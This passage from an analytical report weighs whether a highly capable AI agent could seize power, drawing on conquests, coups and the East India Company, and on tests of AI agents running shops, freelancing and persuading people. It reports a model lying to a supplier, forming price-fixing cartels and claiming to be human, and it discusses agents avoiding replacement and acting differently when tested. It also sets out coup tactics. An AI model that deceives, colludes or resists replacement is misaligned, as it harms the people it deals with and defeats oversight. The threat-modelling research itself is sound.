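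| Expedition | What happened | What differed from Mexico and Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in southern China, 1521–22 | Chinese fleets defeated them twice | A united state with its own guns and warships |
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland, and only four reached Mexico | No rich capital to seize and no lasting allies |
| Francisco de Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–35 | The Maya forced him out twice | Many small states with no common ruler |
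| The Welser bank's colony in Venezuela, 1528–56 | Its governors searched for gold, and the bank lost the colony | No empire to take over |
| Pedro de Alvarado near Quito, 1534 | Many of his men froze in the Andes | Another Spanish force had got there first |
| Hernando de Soto in what is now the southeastern United States, 1539–43 | About half of more than 600 men died, and the rest left | Many separate chiefdoms |
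| Spanish adventurers in Cambodia, 1596–99 | They killed one king and helped enthrone another, but local rivals massacred them | Few reinforcements and several stronger foreign groups |

De Soto's case is the most informative because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He had more men than Pizarro, similar weapons and first-hand experience of capturing an emperor. He repeatedly took chiefs hostage, which often got him food and porters from their people. But each chief controlled only a small area, so he had to start again at the next town. In 1540 Tascalusa, a chief he was holding hostage, led him into an ambush in which the Spaniards lost much of their equipment.

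The same pattern appears elsewhere in Spanish America. The Spaniards quickly took over the Purépecha kingdom in western Mexico and the Muisca states in Colombia, which had powerful rulers and settled farmers who paid tribute. In southern Chile, the Mapuche, who had no central government, killed two Spanish governors and destroyed the Spanish towns in their heartland after 1598. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697.

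These examples can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they aren't a random sample of all expeditions. But they show that better weapons and more experience did not guarantee success. Kokotajlo's claim is stronger if it covers only the great American empires, since the Spaniards attacked two and conquered both. Still, two cases are too few for a useful base rate.

### The East India Company, 1757 to 1803

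The English East India Company was a private business that had traded in India since the early seventeenth century. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town with help from the Royal Navy and then joined a plot against Siraj. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot because Siraj had threatened their wealth.

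At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and Siraj had about 50,000. But Clive had promised to make one of Siraj's commanders, Mir Jafar, the new ruler. Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept most of Siraj's army out of the fighting, and the Company won with fewer than 30 dead. Mir Jafar took the throne and paid the Company about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. Plassey was therefore closer to a coup with foreign backing than to a victory over Bengal.

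The Company also won real battles. In 1764 Mir Jafar's successor joined forces with the ruler of Awadh, a neighbouring state, and the Mughal emperor, whose dynasty had once governed most of India. At Buxar about 7,000 Company troops beat their much larger army. The emperor then gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and its neighbours, where about 20 million people lived.

Clive expected the taxes to leave a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company used tax money to hire Indian soldiers, called sepoys, and drilled them in the European style. It paid them more reliably than most Indian rulers paid their troops, so recruits were easy to find. The soldiers helped it win more territory, which brought in more taxes and made Indian bankers more willing to lend. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in the early 1760s to about 150,000 in 1805, the great majority of them Indian.

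The Company's rivals came close to stopping it. In 1779 the Marathas, a group of allied states in western and central India, forced a Company army to surrender. The next year they formed an alliance with Hyderabad and Mysore, two powerful states in the south, and Mysore destroyed a force of nearly 4,000 Company soldiers. The Company's governor-general, Warren Hastings, broke up the alliance by making separate deals with its members, which left Mysore to fight on alone. Mysore made peace in 1784, and neither side gained territory.

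The three powers never combined against the Company again. Hyderabad and the Marathas helped it defeat Mysore in 1792, and Hyderabad helped it conquer Mysore in 1799. In 1803 the Company fought two of the main Maratha leaders while a third, their rival Holkar, stayed out. It also persuaded many of the European officers in one Maratha army to leave. That September it captured Delhi and took the Mughal emperor under its protection. Holkar went to war the next year, too late for the others to help him.

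Each ruler who stayed out had a reason. Mysore was a more immediate threat to Hyderabad than the Company was, and the Maratha leaders had been fighting each other. Any of these rulers could gain from a deal with the Company, even though its growth hurt them all.

The Company had its own principal-agent problem, since many of its employees in Bengal got rich at its expense. In 1773 it needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government to avoid bankruptcy. Britain also sent warships and regular troops to help it. Without that support, the Company might well have lost to its French or Indian rivals. Even with it, the Company didn't capture Delhi until almost half a century after its victory at Plassey.

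### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state officials to remove the country's leader. It counts an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Attempts became less common after the 1960s, but 12 of the last 18 succeeded.

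A newer count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 41 percent. The true rate for plots could be even lower because many are never discovered, although Powell and Thyne point out that governments also invent plots to justify repression.

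People who expect to fail usually do not try. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate of coups therefore mostly reflects how much risk plotters will accept. If plotters would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If they fear prison or death as much as they want power, they will wait until the chance reaches 50 percent. If failure is three times as bad as success is good, they will wait for 75 percent.

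If Capozza is right, a success rate near one half does not mean that a random group of officers would have an even chance of overthrowing its government. In most countries and years, officers seem to have no opportunity to do so. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, an average of one per country every 25 years.

### Coups as coordination games

A coup usually begins with a small part of the army, so its success depends on what everyone else does. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He treats coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He rejects the view that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

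Like the Afghan garrison commanders in 2021, officers facing a coup mainly want to avoid being on the losing side. The same officers, with the same opinions of the government, might therefore all stay loyal or all join the coup, depending on what they expect each other to do.

Coup plotters try to seize the main radio or television station because a broadcast lets every commander know that the others have heard the same message. A commander who is told by telephone that the coup is winning doesn't know what the others have heard. Singh advises plotters to use the broadcast to say that they have already won and that the rest of the army supports them, rather than to air their grievances. These claims may become true if enough people believe them. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because other officers are more likely to believe such claims from a general.

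The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts most of this theory but thinks Singh relies too much on Ghana, which supplied seven of his eight detailed cases. He also thinks beliefs and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals were sympathetic. The revolt collapsed after the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016 plotters seized a television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

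Orbach is right that beliefs matter, but the Japanese case still fits a coordination game. Once officers knew what the emperor wanted, they could predict what the others would do. The Turkish case is a bigger problem for Singh because it suggests that plotters can no longer control what people hear by seizing one broadcasting station.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were also more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, though this could partly be because weakly defended leaders are easier both to capture and to overthrow. In Niger in 2023, the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the president he was supposed to protect, and the rest of the army accepted the result. On 29 August 2026, other soldiers tried to overthrow Tchiani. They fought his forces in the capital for several hours before the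 government said it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

### What the successes have in common

These groups took over organisations that already worked rather than defeating a whole society. The organisations included the Inca chain of command, Bengal's tax system and the ministries and army of a modern state. Most of the people who fought for these groups or obeyed them were local and had their own reasons for doing so. Their successes are therefore compatible with the failures of much stronger states in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the Americans had to build a government that people would obey.

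Looking useful or harmless also helped these forces. The Tlaxcalans, Atahualpa and Mir Jafar all let a small foreign force get close because they expected to control it or profit from it. If they had known what would follow, they could probably have destroyed it.

The economist James Miller published a much wider collection of precedents in a 2026 essay he wrote with extensive help from AI. He lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with cases where something similar has caused harm. His examples of a more capable agent taking over include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the East India Company, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, Napoleon, rats on oceanic islands and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023.

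Some of these cases illustrate the same mechanism well. In 1644, a Chinese general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels, and they went on to rule China for more than 250 years. But Miller chose cases because they fit his categories, so his collection can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. He includes the Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917, but not the German communists who tried to do so in Berlin in 1919 and failed within days. Some of the successes he includes were also short-lived. Napoleon died in exile, and Alexander the Great's empire broke up soon after his death.

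Societies that learned about earlier conquests could also protect themselves. In 1596 a pilot from a wrecked Spanish ship reportedly told Japanese officials that Spain sent missionaries first and soldiers later. Japan's ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had 26 Christians executed the following year, and a later government expelled the Portuguese in 1639. Neither Spain nor Portugal gained control of any part of Japan by force.

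## What AI agents have achieved in real markets, workplaces and debates

The conquerors, planners and managers in the earlier cases were all human. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have given AI agents jobs that depend on other people, such as running a shop, finishing work for a client or changing somebody's political views. These tests are much smaller than a war, but they are the most direct evidence of how well AI capability translates into results.

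### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its review of this first phase, Anthropic credited Claudius with quickly finding suppliers of unusual goods but said it would not hire the model to run a vending business.

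By December 2025 the shop was profitable. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given them software for tracking customers and stock. According to AllMind's *Project Vend*, the company had also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to sell merchandise, and expanded to three locations. The Decoder credits the profit to better software and more bureaucracy. Rules help because an agent that must look up an item's cost before quoting a price is harder to persuade to sell at a loss. At one point, though, the business had made only $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

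Claudius was still easy to manipulate and prone to legal mistakes. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The two companies also put an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where people quickly manipulated it too, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

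Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and that the score is an average over five such years. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The best model in November 2025 finished with about $5,500, and another reached about $8,000 in February 2026.

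Progress since then has been uneven. According to Distill Intelligence, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, underperformed on the simulation despite using aggressive tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In the vending simulation, its attempts to gain power over others did not make up for whatever it did badly.

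In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, reports that the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, let Luna run it so that they could observe. They gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also got work schedules wrong and placed large unnecessary orders.

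Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Early sales came to only about $2,000. Backlund said Luna could do each necessary task, such as ordering stock and setting reasonable prices, but making a profit might take something more strategic.

Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When told this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona made some business deals and reached 44,000 kronor (roughly $5,000) in sales, but lost money on one event.

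*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment had grown from one vending machine to several shops and cafés in about a year, by June 2026. The typical errors also changed. Claudius failed mostly because customers could talk it into bad deals, while Mona made mistakes because it lacked local knowledge that any barista had after one look at the kitchen. Cameras and better records could supply much of that knowledge. Mona's employees were also willing to correct it, but an agent whose staff wanted it to fail would have had to learn about the stove without their help.

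### Freelance work

AI agents have improved much faster at work that ends with a finished file. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, including animations, floor plans and product designs. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges compared its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the judges accepted the best agent's work on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent.

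By mid-2026 Fable 5 had set the record of 15.8 percent in tests described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects. The next best model listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* scored 21.3 percent.

Part of the earlier rise came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. This makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved, but it matters less when judging what agents can achieve in practice, since anyone who uses one can give it good tools.

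People have to judge the projects because an AI judge was too lenient, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A client would notice the mismatch on opening the model, but the AI judge could not use design software reliably enough to check.

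The index leaves out most of the social side of freelancing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Freelancers also have to find clients, interpret vague briefs, and get paid. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham argued that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

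A test at the research organisation Epoch AI supports them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's general index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is the purest example of a compliance aim, and AI now does better at it than human experts in a direct contest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

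The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
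|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume rather than from finding arguments that no human could. It wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how much people changed their views. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. These results fit Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of AIs, better than Bostrom's, which relies on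 superintelligence.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral. Those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more than the neutral group.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. Fading matters little to a persuader who needs a single signature or bank transfer, but one who needs lasting support would have to persuade people repeatedly.

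The participants were also paid to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when nobody has asked for an argument. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they divided the users into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end each member of the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

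The open conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, covert persuasion had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Much of the difficulty was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though money and work come up far more often than abortion or immigration. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but by the end 40 percent had still never seen it mentioned.

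Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is a weaker argument than a whole conversation, and the median mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 for the conversation. Timing also matters, because people in the third group answered immediately after their conversation, while many in the covert group had last seen the argument weeks earlier. For people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimate rises to 0.14.

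A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a market with other chatbots, the company would lose customers. The obstacles were people's limited attention and their freedom to leave, and a more eloquent chatbot would have had the same trouble getting them to talk about basic income.

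### Forecasting world events

An agent that could predict what people will do would get its way more easily. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that occurs scores 0.09, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

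In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, give or take about a year. AI systems have since beaten many such projections.

Matching human forecasters would matter less for gaining power than it may seem. Forecasting questions are usually about events the forecaster has no part in, such as an election or a change in interest rates. A government planning a war, or an agent planning a takeover, has to predict how people will respond to its own actions, and those people may be trying to surprise it.

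### Teams of agents

Karnofsky's second route needs enormous numbers of AI copies that work well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale by giving the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers.

In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. A program that treated only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent and discharged everyone else would still cost $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

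Teams gave up far more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task predicted well how a team would behave on another.

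Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers finished their own modules, but often none of them ran the complete program on real patient data. An agent in a group that noticed the program was missing sick patients was more likely than a lone agent to ignore this, explain it away or leave it to a colleague. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84 percent of the single agents' advantage. The link was weaker on the news task.

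The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work did not reliably help.

The copies had no rival interests, unlike the Afghan commanders or the East India Company's employees, but they still left part of the job undone. So identical agents can have organisational problems even without a principal-agent problem. But a few sentences of instructions were enough to fix this one. The teams also didn't fail at the work as a whole, because missing more sepsis cases kept costs down. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues found in an earlier paper, on which this one builds, that AI organisations were more effective than single agents but less aligned. In a takeover attempt, poor coordination of this kind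 would probably lead to neglected tasks and avoidable mistakes, and the agents could learn to correct it.

### Is the gap between technical and social results closing?

In mathematics and software, an agent can usually find out within minutes whether it has succeeded, because a proof checker can verify a proof and tests can check a program. It can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can train models on the results. Benchmark scores alone do not show a clear divide between software and business tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on one software test, 49.1 percent on another and 51.4 percent on a test of business workflows, but percentages from different tests are not comparable. The achievements differ more than the scores, since AI systems have produced new proofs and found many security flaws, but no agent has built a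 large business or won a political fight on its own. In the war with Iran, AI sped up the choice of targets but not the search for terms that Iran would accept.

The gap is closing quickly for work that a client can judge by looking at it. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. The trend is harder to see for results that depend on how people respond over time. Project Vend went from a loss to a profit in about six months, but Anthropic changed the tools and the rules along with the models. Nobody has yet had a series of newer models run the same street-front shop. AI is already more persuasive than experts in conversation, but its influence in ordinary use is limited because these conversations rarely take place.

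All of these tests were short. Agents had a day per project in the Remote Labor Index, the covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, and the only test to cover a full year was a simulation. Over a plan that takes years, small errors have time to add up, but an agent also has time to learn from them.

The agents also had little money. Luna's $100,000 would not cover many months of rent and wages in San Francisco. A system with billions could hire experienced managers, buy a working business, or pay people to take part in the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive. In this respect, the tests probably understate what a well-funded agent could do.

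These experiments probably overstate how well an AI agent would do against people determined to stop it. Anthropic's employees were playing when they talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and no rival campaign contacted Hackenburg's participants the next day to argue the other side. Most people in these experiments were paid to take part or were curious, and none had reason to fear what would happen if the agent succeeded.

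## Which obstacles would hold back a highly capable AI agent

Some of the obstacles that recur in the historical cases come from the limits of people and human organisations, so an AI agent might avoid them. Others come from the physical world or from opponents, and every actor has to deal with them. Unlike generals and chief executives, an AI agent would also start with no legal rights and no computers of its own.

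Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital minds. These minds read and think faster as computers improve, and they can hold far more in working memory. They can move between machines, pause for any length of time, or run as multiple copies that start with the same memories. The copies can then share what each one learns.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each obstacle would affect an AI agent that is more capable than any person but still runs on computers that people control.

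| Obstacle | Case | Likely effect on an AI agent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waning resolve and domestic politics | The United States in Vietnam | Much weaker, though owners can stop paying for the agent | Medium |
| False reports from subordinates | The Great Leap Forward | Weaker where copies do the work, unchanged where people do | Medium |
| Limits on computation | Soviet planning | Mostly gone, except for extremely detailed plans | High |
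| Missing local knowledge | The United States in Afghanistan | Remains, but copies can share what each one learns | Medium |
| Time for experiments and construction | Ford's rubber plantation | Remains for plans that need new physical things | High |
| Opponents who adapt | Iran and the Strait of Hormuz | Remains in long contests, matters less in short ones | Medium |
| Limits to prediction | The fall of Kabul | Remains, but quick reactions make up for much of it | Medium |
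| Need for human cooperation | Facebook's Libra | Remains until machines can do the physical work | High |
| No legal standing | Facebook's Libra | Worse, unless people act as its front | Medium |
| Little trust | Japan's expulsion of the Portuguese | Worse, but usefulness may outweigh it | Low |
| Dependence on others' equipment | The Afghan army's contractors | Worse at first, then weaker as computing gets cheaper | Medium |

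### Resolve

American voters grew tired of the war in Vietnam, which did not threaten their survival. An AI agent has no voters to answer to, and it does not get bored or age, so it could follow a plan through years of slow progress. It could also resume from saved memory after a breakdown.

However, persistence helps only if the goal stays the same. Developers often replace their models, and the next one may have a different goal. An agent that waits ten years for a good opportunity has to avoid replacement throughout, or get its successors to share its goal. It also depends on someone paying for its electricity, and a company can cancel an unprofitable agent as easily as Ford's grandson sold the rubber plantations. An agent that expects its developers to replace it soon might therefore act before it is ready. Tests so far have been too short to show whether AI agents would keep the same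 goal through years of changes to their memory and software.

### What copies can and cannot fix

Chinese officials made up harvest figures in 1958 because they feared for their careers. A copy of an AI agent would have no separate career to protect, and it could hand over its full records instead of a summary. Genewein and colleagues add that human organisations need many layers of managers because people exchange information slowly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, giving people fewer chances to soften bad news on its way up. But these advantages apply only to work that the copies do themselves, because people could still lie to an agent that relied on them for harvest figures.

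Copies can also all make the same honest mistake. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the errors had been independent, the market should have been more accurate than any one copy.

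*N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.7, ten copies were therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. The market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone at 70.2 percent, and markets of 5 to 40 copies did about equally well.

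Preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer, caused part of the correlation between the agents' errors. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. All of these models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike.

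Different AI systems also share some blind spots. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that coding agents had written separately for the same task. Among the 158 pairs by different agents for which a correlation between failures could be calculated, there were 87 in which both programs failed on exactly the same tests. The share was only a little higher for pairs by the same agent (34 of 52).

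How alike models look depends partly on what the analyst assumes independent answers would look like. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that changing this assumption can make the similarity almost disappear. For example, if some questions are harder than others, even unrelated forecasters will tend to miss the same ones. The choice of assumption affects whether shared training is to blame for the similarity, but it matters less to an agent that hopes to avoid mistakes by running more copies, since the extra copies would miss the hard questions too.

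Shared errors do little harm when copies can divide the work or check the results. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for security flaws much faster than one could. The errors are most dangerous in judgements that nobody can check in advance, such as whether a government is bluffing. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that shared errors in a market do not average out as the number of agents grows, and that they can compound over time because the agents' decisions change the conditions they all face next.

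Copying also helps people trying to stop the agent. Its developers can put a saved copy in the same situation thousands of times and watch what it does, which no general could do with an enemy commander. A capable system might recognise the test and behave differently, but a trick that fools one copy would probably fool many others.

Copies can also become less alike as they gain different experiences, and rival companies may give them opposing instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together. Researchers could test this by giving teams of these models, in different sizes, a long project with no answer key and having outside experts count the mistakes.

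### Computation

Gosplan's officials could not finish their calculations by hand, but modern computers could do most of that work. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that still no computer could examine every sequence of events that might affect a plan. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen concludes that no intelligence could achieve an open-ended goal such as removing every possible obstacle.

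The chess example weakens this conclusion. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences, yet they beat every human player because they only need to choose better moves than their opponents. Similarly, an AI agent would need to remove only the obstacles that would stop it.

### Local knowledge

American soldiers in Vietnam went home after about a year and took what they had learned with them. An AI agent could keep everything it learned, and a copy that knew how one district worked could pass that knowledge to copies in the next district.

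Even if copies of an AI agent could share what they learn, one of them would have to learn it first. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that much of a society's knowledge is in its habits and equipment. A factory's owner benefits from everything its designers worked out, even if nobody wrote it down. Other knowledge comes only from acting, such as offering a price to see who accepts it. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching somebody else make decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For instance, a recording of a good negotiator shows what they said, but not what they knew or why they held back.

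Sensors would help with some of this, but less with people's intentions, which Heylighen gives as a reason why no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when. If AI agents opened many shops in different countries, we could judge from their mistakes how much knowledge carries over. Fewer beginner's errors in each new place would mean that sharing knowledge works, but if the errors came back in every new country, much of the knowledge would be local.

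### Experiments and construction

Ford's botanists had to wait years for their rubber trees to grow. Genewein and colleagues count this kind of delay among the basic limits on superintelligence. Physical processes happen in real time, and computers cannot simulate living things, economies or societies precisely enough to replace every experiment.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for deliveries, test results and building work. If an AI system thinks a hundred times faster than people, the 60 days shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 40.6 days, which is about two and a half times as fast. Greater intelligence could get it below 40 days only by shortening the waiting. Grace makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician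 John von Neumann.

An AI agent could shorten the waiting with better experiments, and could avoid most of it by using things that already exist. The East India Company took over Bengal's tax system instead of creating one, and an AI agent might use existing computers, companies or weapons. Waiting therefore mostly holds back plans that need new factories or inventions. A good measure of how large this obstacle still is would be the time between an AI system designing something, such as a drug or a chip, and a company producing it in quantity.

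### Opponents who adapt

Iran could not defeat the US Navy, so it closed a shipping route. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that current methods prepare AI systems badly for such responses. In the standard theory, an action in a given situation has a fixed probability of leading to a particular new situation. When other people can watch the agent, this probability also depends on its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, because people change their habits, institutions change their rules, and developers retrain competing AI systems in response.

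Trivedi and colleagues call the result self-undermining, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the faster others remove it. Suppose an agent discovers that a company never checks invoices below $10,000. The company may never notice one false invoice a year, but it will soon start checking smaller invoices if the agent sends a hundred a week.

Genewein and colleagues reply that this is not a limit on intelligence in principle. Their measure of intelligence covers changing environments and cooperation with others, so a system that scored well would have to handle opponents who adapt. But they agree that the usual testing of AI on mostly fixed tasks is not enough to produce such a system.

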